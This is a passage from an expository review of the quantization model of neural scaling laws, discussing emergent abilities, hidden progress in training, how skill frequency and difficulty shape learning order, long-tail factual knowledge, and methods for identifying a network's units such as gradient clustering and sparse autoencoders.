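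P = exp(−C × N × S^(−α))

where C and α are positive constants. P is close to zero for small networks and approaches 1 for very large ones. Yue and colleagues concluded that emergence is a predictable result of a smooth law for single tokens.

The formula does give an S-shaped curve, but with the measured exponents it rises extremely slowly. When only the top guess counts, α was below 0.1. Even at 0.1, raising P from 1% to 50% would take about 170 million times as many parameters. This factor is the same for answers of any length, because longer answers move the rise to larger networks without making it steeper on the usual logarithmic scale for size. For P to rise from 1% to 50% with a tenfold increase in parameters, α would have to be about 0.8.

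Right-or-wrong scoring can exaggerate a jump, but it can't create one from the slow improvement typical of ordinary text. The GPT-3 models must have been improving at the individual digits of sums much faster than at predicting text in general, and that still needs an explanation. Gradual improvement in the number of wrong tokens doesn't rule out quanta either. That number is an average over many questions, only some of which require carrying, so it could hide sudden gains just as the average loss does.

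### Jumps that remain under continuous scoring

Multiple-choice tests are harder to explain with Schaeffer's argument, because the answer may be a single letter, so there is no long string of tokens in which small errors could multiply. On some of these tests, the probability of the right answer at first rises no faster than the probabilities of the wrong ones as networks grow, and they separate only in larger networks.

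For example, a small network might give each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 1%, because it hasn't learned that one of them should come next. A larger network that has learned this might give each letter 24%. The loss on the correct letter would fall from 4.6 to 1.4, yet the larger network would be no better at choosing among the answers. A continuous measure can therefore improve smoothly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In the quantization model, learning the format would be one quantum, and learning the subject matter would involve others.

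*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in their training, using MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. It compared accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error in the predicted probabilities). All three began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain value. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the Brier score removed the jumps in another family of models, LaMDA, so the outcome seems to depend on the test and the models. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), similarly concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others.

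*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence that some jumps are real. The researchers trained networks with hundreds of different random seeds. In one experiment, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 networks split into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. Above a minimum size, the share of successful networks rose gradually. Someone who trained a single network at each size might see a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

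The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. Michaud and colleagues had suggested testing whether the mean loss across seeds falls smoothly. But the mean would also fall smoothly if each network either had the skill or lacked it and the chance of having it rose gradually, so distinguishing these cases requires looking at individual networks. Michaud's later check is informative because individual networks made partial progress.

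Repeating the experiment with large language models would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reset its last layers to random values, and trained it further on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU questions, some copies scored close to zero on the test, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The copies' losses on the test also formed separate groups, whereas their losses on the training text formed a single smooth hump. The copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to produce a valid answer letter, so the jump was in a basic skill rather than in knowledge of law or chemistry.

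A third experiment gives mixed evidence. Small networks had to turn statements into questions, which in English means moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. The training examples also fit a cruder rule based on word order. Most six-layer networks followed the correct rule every time on new sentences, and some never did. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%. The same skill was all-or-nothing in the larger networks but partial in the smaller ones, although a network of any size is supposed to either have a quantum or lack it.

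Zhao and colleagues chose tasks where they had reason to expect sudden gains and tested networks mostly on problems unlike those in the training data. Their results show that discrete learning happens but not that it is common in ordinary prediction.

### Gradual progress beneath a flat loss

Even a real jump in performance can happen without a sudden change inside the network. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied networks learning a single parity problem, in which the answer depends on a few bits hidden among many irrelevant ones. With nearly all the network designs they tried, the error stayed at the level of random guessing for a long time and then fell rapidly.

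This is probably not a random search, although it looks like one. A random search would succeed almost immediately in some runs, but in a million training runs, none succeeded that quickly. The time a network took also depended mainly on the starting values of its parameters, and hardly at all on which random examples it was trained on.

Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that, from the beginning of training, the average update treats the connections from the relevant bits slightly differently from all the others. These differences accumulate over many updates until the relevant bits dominate. Knowing only some of the bits doesn't help in guessing a parity, so the network's answers barely improve until the process is almost complete. For one idealized design, they proved that the error stays at about 49% or more for nearly all of training. In ordinary networks, they saw the parameters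 move steadily while both loss and accuracy were flat.

The result supports Nanda's explanation of phase changes, which is that the parts of a computation develop slowly because each is of little use without the others. It also shows that, on parity, saying a network has "learned or not learned" a quantum describes its answers well but its internal state poorly, since the network can be most of the way to learning the quantum before its answers improve.

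The task alone doesn't determine how suddenly the answers improve, either. In two of the designs, which used an unusual mathematical function in their neurons, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau. If one network can learn a problem suddenly and another can learn it steadily, then discreteness can't be a property of the data alone, although the idea of a single Q Sequence for all networks might suggest that it is.

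### Sudden changes beneath a smooth loss

A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such changes in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They addressed polygenic tokens, whose prediction depends on several skills, by trying to separate each skill's contribution to the loss.

They began with a network of 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the digits of the answers by the shape of their loss curves, the groups corresponded largely to the position of the digit, not to whether the sum required carrying a one. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one, and with random digits a carry is needed nearly half of the time anyway.

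Kangaslahti and colleagues then split each loss curve into parts. A training update changes every parameter at once, so one can picture it as a movement through a space with a dimension for each parameter. Like any movement, it can be divided into components along different directions. For a token x and a direction b, the change in loss due to movement along b is approximately

(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

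plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over the course of training gives each token a separate loss curve for every direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the directions in which the loss curved most steeply at successive points in training, discarded those along which the average loss rose, and grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes. They called the method POLCA.

POLCA's best group was 97% carries, compared with 79% for an older method that assigns changes in loss to individual parameters. Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted groups with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning that progress accelerated most, on average, after the overall loss had levelled off. About 36% of POLCA's groups had one, compared with 2% for the older method and none for the ordinary loss curves.

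The finding about carries is more convincing than the count of hidden breakthroughs, which depends on a generous definition. Every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, even if it bends gently, so a late bend counts as a breakthrough whether or not it is abrupt. Some of the curves that Kangaslahti and colleagues plotted do change suddenly, but we can't tell from the 36% figure how many do.

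They also applied the method to a 40-million-parameter network trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" followed the first clause of a sentence. Its curve dropped at a definite time, although the ordinary loss on those tokens fell smoothly. Another direction lowered the loss on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun but raised it on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Such a direction seems to involve a choice between two readings, whereas the quantization model describes learning as adding one useful item after another.

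This is the best answer so far to Michaud's worry about epicycles. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the network's own parameters to separate a smooth curve into parts, rather than just assuming it was made up of steps, and in the case of carrying, the parts matched a recognizable skill. However, they acknowledged that one direction may mix several concepts and that other directions might separate them better. Both networks had only three layers, and the method becomes computationally demanding for larger ones.

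### The weak quanta hypothesis

In the 2026 essay, Michaud describes a "weak quanta hypothesis" that networks learn only some skills discretely. This fits the evidence much better than the original conjecture that they learn everything discretely. Adding very long numbers and answering with a valid letter appear to be all-or-nothing skills in at least some networks. But the loss on most tokens declines gradually, and retrained models often end up partway between having a skill and lacking it.

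The scaling laws can still be derived under the weaker hypothesis, but it no longer implies that a string of ones and zeros can describe everything a network has learned. It also doesn't specify how many skills are discrete, or which ones, so it is little help in forecasting which abilities will appear suddenly.

Michaud also concedes that no clean experiment could now falsify the theory. A sharp curve supports it, while a gradual one could reflect either many small quanta or a skill that networks learn gradually. Because the theory sets no minimum size for a quantum, even partial progress on a seemingly indivisible skill could mean that the skill consists of two smaller ones.

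Claims about particular skills are easier to test. A researcher could name a skill in advance, predict that it is a single quantum, and train a few hundred networks of about the size at which it first appears. If many of them acquired only half the skill, the prediction would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues came close to doing this for addition, but nobody has done it for a representative sample of the skills a language model learns.

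## Does frequency decide what a model learns?

The second conjecture of the quantization model is that the order in which networks learn quanta depends on how useful each one is for reducing loss. In the simplest version of the theory, that means how often each is used. The main evidence was multitask sparse parity, where all the subtasks were equally hard and none depended on another, so only frequency and luck could affect the order. Real skills differ in difficulty, and many build on others, so frequency may matter less for them.

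### Rare skills can catch up

Michaud and colleagues assumed that the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used, so a skill ten times rarer should take ten times as long. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Physics of Skill Learning* by training a small network on two unrelated parity problems, one ten times rarer than the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare problem only after it had finished learning the common one, but the rare problem took only about twice as long to learn. They call this the Domino effect, because each skill starts to improve when the previous one is complete.

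During training, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter changed. Common skills contribute more to the gradient than rare ones because more examples require them.

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, changes each parameter in proportion to its entry in the gradient. A skill that is ten times rarer has a tenth of the effect on each update and takes about ten times as long to learn, as the quantization model assumes. Another optimizer, SignGD, uses only the sign of each entry and moves every parameter by the same fixed amount. While the network is learning the common skill, that skill determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned it, the common skill's contribution to the gradient vanishes, so the rare skill determines the signs and the network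 learns it at full speed. With SignGD, the delay before the network learns the rare skill is therefore about the same however rare that skill is.

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative of it. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, Adam fell between the other two optimizers: rarer skills took longer, but less than proportionally. They also summarized the competition between skills in a formula. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, and p_i is the skill's frequency, then the rate at which the network learns it is proportional to

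p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0)

where N_0 represents the part of each update lost to noise. Suppose that there are two skills, one ten times rarer than the other, and no noise. The rare skill at first accounts for 9% of each update. When the network has learned 99% of the common skill, it has learned only 37% of the rare one, but the rare one now accounts for 86% of each update.

In these simulations, the network still learned skills in order of frequency, and only the timing changed, which affects the scaling exponents. If every skill takes as long as the one before, the exponent for training steps should equal the exponent for parameters. The corrected Chinchilla values are closer to this prediction than to the original one. The Domino effect could also explain why rare subtasks took less time than expected in multitask sparse parity. When Liu and colleagues repeated that experiment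 with several settings of Adam, the best settings gave exponents between the two predictions.

A clean Domino effect seems to require large differences in frequency. In simulations with many skills of more similar frequency, the learning curves were smoother. But the experiment with two problems shows that how soon a network learns a rare skill depends partly on what else is in the training data.

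### Skills that depend on other skills

A network can also fail to learn a common skill because it lacks something the skill depends on. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) extended multitask sparse parity so that some problems combined others. One experiment had four basic subtasks, each of which was to compute the parity of a separate group of four bits out of 64. A composite problem was to compute the parity of all 16 of those bits.

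The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five kinds of problem, and 27 of them learned the composite problem within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. They also trained 40 networks on the composite problem alone, and none learned it within that limit. The networks were therefore less likely to learn the composite problem when it was five times as frequent in the training data.

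This is partly because there are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the four basic parities can solve the composite problem by combining their results, so it never has to find all 16 bits at once.

Networks with two hidden layers could calculate the basic parities in one layer and combine them in the next. They learned the composite problem much faster than networks with one hidden layer. Of the 40 networks with one hidden layer, 19 succeeded. But even networks with one hidden layer learned faster when the training data included the basic subtasks, so the subtasks must also help in some other way.

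Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark described the task as fairly contrived. They pointed out that in many domains developers can train a specialized network on that domain's data alone, as they do for self-driving cars. Parity is also an extreme case, because most language skills probably offer more reward for partial progress. Still, if even a few important skills have strict prerequisites, use frequency alone can't be enough to predict when a network will learn them.

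### Frequency divided by difficulty

Minniti and colleagues propose a rule that takes both frequency and prerequisites into account. Suppose that a fraction p of training examples call for a quantum the network lacks. Each update moves the network towards that quantum by an amount proportional to p × s, where s is how steeply the loss on those examples falls in that direction. If the network has a distance d to go, the time it needs is proportional to d/(p × s). They call d/s the conditional complexity of the quantum, κ, because it depends on what the network has already learned. Among the quanta within reach, the network should next learn the one with the highest priority:

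priority = p / κ

For example, a network might find it hard to learn to calculate x^8 directly, even if every training example requires it. But if it has already learned to square a number, it only needs to square three times in a row. Learning to square lowers κ for x^8 and leaves p unchanged. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, so it ignores the competition between skills that causes the Domino effect.

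Minniti and colleagues first tested the effect of frequency on its own. They trained a network on 64 two-bit parity tasks, where the kth most common task appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through about 0 (unrelated orders) to −1 (the reverse order). Four repetitions gave values between −0.63 and −0.77.

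Frequency clearly matters, but the network still learned the tasks in an order that differed noticeably from their order of frequency. This happened even though the conditions were about as favourable to frequency as possible, since the tasks all had the same form and none depended on another. Minniti and colleagues attribute the differences to some tasks being easier for the network to learn and to overlaps between the bits the tasks used.

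In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues made some tasks depend on others. Each "parent" task required computing a parity. Each "child" task combined the parent's answer with a second parity using NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. They varied how often the child tasks appeared compared with their parents and counted how often the network learned the child first.

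| Frequency of child relative to parent | Child learned first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

If frequency alone decided the order, the child would have come first in nearly all cases, since it was always the more frequent task. The results fit the rule that priority depends on both frequency and difficulty. The parent was also not a strict prerequisite, since the network usually learned a frequent enough child without having learned the parent, apparently by a more direct route. The mixture of training data can therefore determine whether two skills depend on each other in a network.

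In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency, and each additional level of depth increased learning time by about 14%. This effect is mild compared with the composite parity problem, on which all 40 networks failed. The difference is probably because the child tasks in the hierarchy reward partial progress. Knowing one of the two inputs to NAND already improves the guess, so a network can learn a child task in stages.

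The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows how to measure κ for skills used in ordinary language. Without an independent measure, the rule can fit any order of learning, because any skill a network learned late can be called difficult. Apart from parity tasks, Minniti and colleagues have applied their approach only to a small network that turns numerals into words.

### The order in real language models

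The best evidence about the order in which real language models learn skills comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a string of letters, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple operations together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 versions of each model, saved over up to the first trillion tokens of training, and counted a task as learned when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison.

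Different models learned the tasks in similar orders. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to strings and finding facts in a short passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and then multi-step arithmetic. Even Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on much more computer code, had a rank correlation of 0.87.

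The agreement depends on how one defines learning. When the threshold for learning a task was a fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. Liu, Sun and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds are more meaningful, because a weak model might reach half its best score without being able to do the task. This is reasonable, but fixed thresholds could exaggerate the agreement. The researchers put all the tasks a model never learned into a single group at the end of its order, so tasks too hard for every model counted as agreement.

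In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one of the parts, and in three cases before both. The count of 54 overstates how often the composite task came later, because it includes ties, which are likely when so few versions of each model are available. Some of the exceptions may be due to the design of the tests. The three cases where the composite task came before both parts all involved giving the first letter of something. The simple version of that task used whole sentences while the composite versions used single words, so the simple version may have been harder.

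The researchers also tried to predict the learning curve of each composite task from the curves of other tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. Their predictions were off by an average of 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, when they used all the other tasks, and by 19 to 32 points when they used only simple ones. Learning to combine skills therefore seems to involve something beyond the separate skills, and a theory of independent quanta would have to include it as another quantum.

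Liu, Sun and colleagues didn't measure how often the training data called for each skill, so their study can't show that frequency caused the order in which skills were learned. Models trained on different collections of text should learn skills in similar orders whether frequency or difficulty decides the order. Most large collections contain similar things, and multi-step arithmetic is harder than copying in any of them. Copying is probably both the most common skill on their list and the easiest.

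### Why rare cases are worth learning

These tests concern skills that fairly small networks can learn. Most quanta in the Q Sequence would be much rarer. The quantization model requires that these rarer quanta together make a large difference, because otherwise the loss would soon stop falling. An argument originally about image recognition gives some reason to think that rare cases do matter.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, set out to explain why networks that classify images also fit unusual and even mislabelled examples. Feldman defines a network as having memorized an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have otherwise. Many researchers saw memorization as a fault, because a network that memorizes its training examples may have failed to find the general pattern.

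Feldman treats each class of images as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. One subpopulation of the class "bird" might be herons photographed from below. A training set of n images will contain only one example of some subpopulations. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all images, it will probably turn up again, and memorizing the example will help the network classify the new images. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorizing the example is almost useless. An algorithm can't distinguish these two cases using a single image, so it has to memorize both kinds of example to benefit from the useful ones.

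Feldman also calculated how much error a network adds by not memorizing. Each time it fails to fit the only example of a subpopulation, its expected error rises by at least f, the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set. Suppose the training set has 50,000 images, with ten equally common classes and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the subpopulation at rank k has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Then f is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the images are the only examples of their subpopulation. A network that didn't memorize these images would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher, which is substantial given that the lowest possible error in this example is about 15%.

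Feldman's argument depends on a long tail, because without subpopulations whose frequencies are near 1/n, a network would lose almost no accuracy by ignoring single examples. The argument doesn't require knowledge to be discrete, and the subpopulations don't have to match categories that people would recognize. Feldman's result concerns what an accurate learner must do after seeing one example, whereas Michaud and colleagues assume that networks need many examples to learn a quantum.

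In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and for each image compared the networks trained on it with the rest. For about 32% of the images, training on the image raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. When they removed all of these images from the training data, accuracy on new images fell by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number at random.

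They also found 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, that depended on particular memorized training images. Of these, 1,298 depended noticeably on only one training image, and in most cases the test and training images looked obviously alike. The theory predicts this, but the effects are modest. Removing the memorized images lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points more than removing random ones, though people might have expected atypical images to matter less than ordinary ones.

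It isn't clear how far the theory extends. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes later mathematical results that also show memorization is necessary, but cautions that they may not apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare cases can also be useful because a network can combine them to handle cases it has never seen. If that is right, the use frequency of a rare piece of knowledge includes cases that look quite unlike the example the network learned it from.

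### Rare facts in language models

For language models, the most direct evidence of a long tail comes from factual questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in a set of trivia. For the question of where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

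The result doesn't seem to be due to questions about obscure things being harder. On a similar set of questions, people who could read the relevant text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. This is better evidence about frequency than any of the studies of skills in language models, because the researchers changed the frequency and observed the effect.

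Accuracy rose gradually as the number of relevant documents increased a thousandfold, which fits the idea that networks learn common things before rare ones. If a network learned every fact after the same number of examples, accuracy would have jumped at that number. The rise may have been gradual partly because the document counts were inexact. In a manual check of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Facts may also differ in difficulty, as they would under the rule proposed by Minniti and colleagues.

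Larger models knew more rare facts. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy in the BLOOM family rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models might need around a quadrillion parameters to answer such questions well. That projection came from older models, but researchers still find that larger models know more rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this pattern to estimate undisclosed model sizes from the obscure facts the models can recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines model size and topic frequency in one formula for predicting factual recall.

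Frequency still matters in more recent models, but not in the same way for all of them. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measured the accuracy of longer texts that models wrote about popular and obscure subjects. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on the popular ones and between 0.50 and 0.63 on the obscure ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided subjects into three levels of popularity and measured both recall, the share of known facts that a model produced, and precision, the share of its statements that were correct. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 0.34 at the two lower levels and 0.47 at the highest, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62 as popularity rose. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose. Llama 4 Scout had a recall of only about 0.09 at every level.

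These comparisons use rough substitutes for frequency. Because developers rarely publish their training data, *Beyond Questions* measured a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a public database. Even if a subject has many statements there, the model may not have read about it often. GPT-5.4's lower precision on popular subjects may also mean that it attempted more statements about them.

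*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) raises a more serious problem for the quantization model. It distinguishes encoding a fact, which means storing it somewhere in the network, from recalling it when asked. It compares facts from the least-viewed fifth of a set of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Frontier models had encoded nearly as many of the rare facts as of the popular ones, and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular ones. The difference was much larger in smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B. But frontier models were worse at recalling rare facts directly, even when they had encoded them.

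In the smaller models, the results look much as the quantization model would predict, with rare facts missing because the network has run out of room or hasn't seen them often enough. In the largest models, a rare fact can be present but hard to use, so we can't simply say the network has or hasn't learned it. One could treat storing a fact and recalling it as separate quanta, but the theory didn't predict that division. The study also doesn't cover the rarest facts. Even an unpopular Wikipedia page covers a subject that somebody thought worth an article, and many facts on the web are much more obscure.

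### Facts and procedures

Kandpal and colleagues could count the documents relevant to a fact because a fact involves particular names. A procedure such as calculating a slope or solving an equation has no fixed wording, and a model can learn it from examples that share no names or numbers.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how models learn the two kinds of knowledge. They estimated how much each document in a 2.5-billion-token sample of the training data had influenced the answers of two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. Some questions asked for facts, and others were simple mathematical problems of three types.

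For factual questions, each answer depended on a mostly different set of documents. For mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same type. Many of the most influential documents demonstrated a method by working through a formula or giving code for the calculation. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models solved these problems by applying a general method drawn from many documents, rather than by looking up the answers.

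The finding is based on a small sample of the training data and on simple mathematical problems. The sharing was also between problems of the same type, so it doesn't show that the models had one procedure for all mathematical reasoning. However, it does suggest that a procedure's use frequency should be counted across all the problems it applies to. A particular sum may never have appeared in the training data, while the method for solving it appeared thousands of times with other numbers. Counting appearances of the sum would then badly underestimate how often the network had been trained on the method.

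Networks can also learn procedures from data that contains no facts about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training language models on abstract, structured data before training them on ordinary text, computer code or mathematics. The abstract data improved what the models learned from the later data, and the two kinds of data had complementary benefits. So a network's ability to carry out a procedure may depend partly on practice with different material, which makes it even harder to estimate how often the procedure is used.

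The evidence for a long tail is therefore strongest for facts. There are a vast number of facts, most are rare, and larger models know more of the rare ones. Procedures may also have a long tail, since few texts use specialized techniques such as converting dates between ancient calendars, and there are many such techniques. But nobody has counted how often each of a large number of procedures is needed in the training data, or shown that these frequencies follow a power law.

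The loss curve combines the effects of facts and procedures, so if most rare quanta are facts, the α inferred from the curve mainly reflects how much facts differ in frequency. The procedures used in arithmetic could have a quite different frequency distribution, with a few general methods accounting for a much larger share of use.

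## Can the units be identified and counted?

To measure how often a model uses each of its skills, researchers first need a list of those skills. In the parity experiments they had one, because they had designed the tasks themselves. They have no such list for a language model, and the methods for drawing one up produce different numbers of units and even different kinds of unit.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

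Michaud and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023 with a method they called Quanta Discovery from Gradients. It compares the gradients of the loss on individual tokens. Parameters that play no part in predicting a token should have entries close to zero in that token's gradient. If a model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should therefore have large entries for the same parameters. The method has four steps:

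1. Take 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts with a loss below 0.1, which means that it gives each of them a probability above 90%.
2. Compute the gradient for each token, and scale all the gradients to the same length so that they differ only in direction.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients. A small angle suggests a shared mechanism.
4. Divide the tokens into a chosen number of clusters, so that gradients within a cluster are more alike than gradients in different clusters.

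Confident predictions suit the purpose because the model presumably has some mechanism for making them, and perhaps only one. Michaud and colleagues also left out tokens the model could have copied from earlier in the passage, because these were very common and the method clustered them poorly. This is awkward because it excludes the work of induction heads.

Many but not all of the 400 clusters had a recognizable theme. In most of them, though not in the number-sequence cluster, the model was predicting the same token every time, usually for a consistent reason. One cluster consisted of line breaks in text with a fixed line width, where a new line starts when the next word won't fit. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster contained only the word "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained nouns that the story had already mentioned.

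Clustering can't show how many quanta there are, because the researcher chooses the number of clusters. The method also puts each token in exactly one cluster, although most tokens seem to depend on several quanta. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that this single assignment was probably unrealistic.

The researchers still hoped to use the sizes of the clusters to test the third conjecture. If use frequencies follow a power law, a graph of cluster size against rank should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, and Pythia's loss curve implied a slope of about −1.08. Some of the graphs weren't straight, and their shape varied with the number of clusters, so the researchers overlaid many graphs and measured the slope of their outer edge. It was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the predicted −1.08, but also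 with −1.35, the slope that the corrected Chinchilla exponent would imply.

When tested on multitask sparse parity, the method gave a slope of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4, even though every example depended on exactly one known subtask. If the method made the same error on language, the true slope would be about −1.5 and would no longer match the theory. The clusters are good evidence that even a very small language model has many distinguishable skills, but they provide little evidence about how the frequencies of those skills are distributed.

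### Features that split

A more common approach is to study a network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes each token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the same neuron is often active on many unrelated kinds of text. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more things than it has neurons, so it has to spread each one over many neurons.

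A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to undo this. It rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Training rewards it for reproducing the activations accurately while using few features at a time. Many of the resulting features are active on recognizable kinds of text, which suggests that they might be quanta and that we could count them.

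One obstacle is that the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. With a larger dictionary, a broad feature tends to split into several narrower ones. A small dictionary might contain one feature for dates, and a larger one might contain separate features for dates in letters, court rulings and recipes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every training example and describe nothing general.

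Bushnaq and colleagues measured the effect using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation instead of reproducing its activations. When they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 entries to about 32,000, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. They also confirmed that the larger dictionaries were mostly splitting features rather than finding new ones. A count obtained this way therefore depends on the dictionary at least as much as on the network.

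### Features that lie on a curve

Features can also be fragments of something continuous. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. Gradient clustering had identified this same skill as a single cluster in a much smaller model.

The task is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives tokens that don't directly show their length in characters. Suppose the lines in a document have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" and a full stop would not. To predict correctly, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, calculate the remaining space and compare it with the length of the word it is about to predict.

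Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten that tracked the number of characters in the current line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features were active at once, and their relative strengths indicated the count more precisely.

The researchers then averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. The ten features were like markers along this curve. When the researchers erased the part of the activations that contained the curve, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. When they moved the activations to a different point on the curve, the model broke the line as if the count had changed.

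A curve has practical advantages. On a straight line, 150 positions would either be too close together to distinguish or require very large activations at one end, and giving each position its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve can also be rotated. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width when little room is left. One such head responds almost equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

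The question of how many units the model uses to count characters therefore has at least three defensible answers: ten features, one curve, or the collection of attention heads that build and read the curve. Gurnee and colleagues consider the features and the curve equally valid descriptions but argue that the features impose a "complexity tax" by breaking one simple object into many pieces. Splitting was only a modest problem here. Dictionaries of three sizes contained very similar counting features, although some features for the same range of counts differed in whether they responded more strongly to long lines or to positions near the end of a line.

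The curve's importance may also vary with line width. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a helix-shaped representation of the count barely affected line breaking at widths within the training range but caused more errors on wider lines. A model may have another way to handle ordinary widths.

Curved representations don't fit easily into the quantization model because a position on a curve can be more or less precise. A network might learn to estimate the count to within 20 characters, then 10, then 5, with no single point at which it acquires the skill. Gurnee and colleagues studied a trained model, so their results don't show whether it learned to count this way. But finding a set of ten features is no evidence that the network learned ten separate things.

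### Taking the parameters apart

Quanta are supposed to take up parameters, so one might look for them directly in a network's parameters. In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others introduced two methods for doing this that recovered known mechanisms from toy networks. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a third version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

Most of a network's parameters belong to matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. The method approximates each matrix W as a sum of much simpler ones, called subcomponents:

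W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

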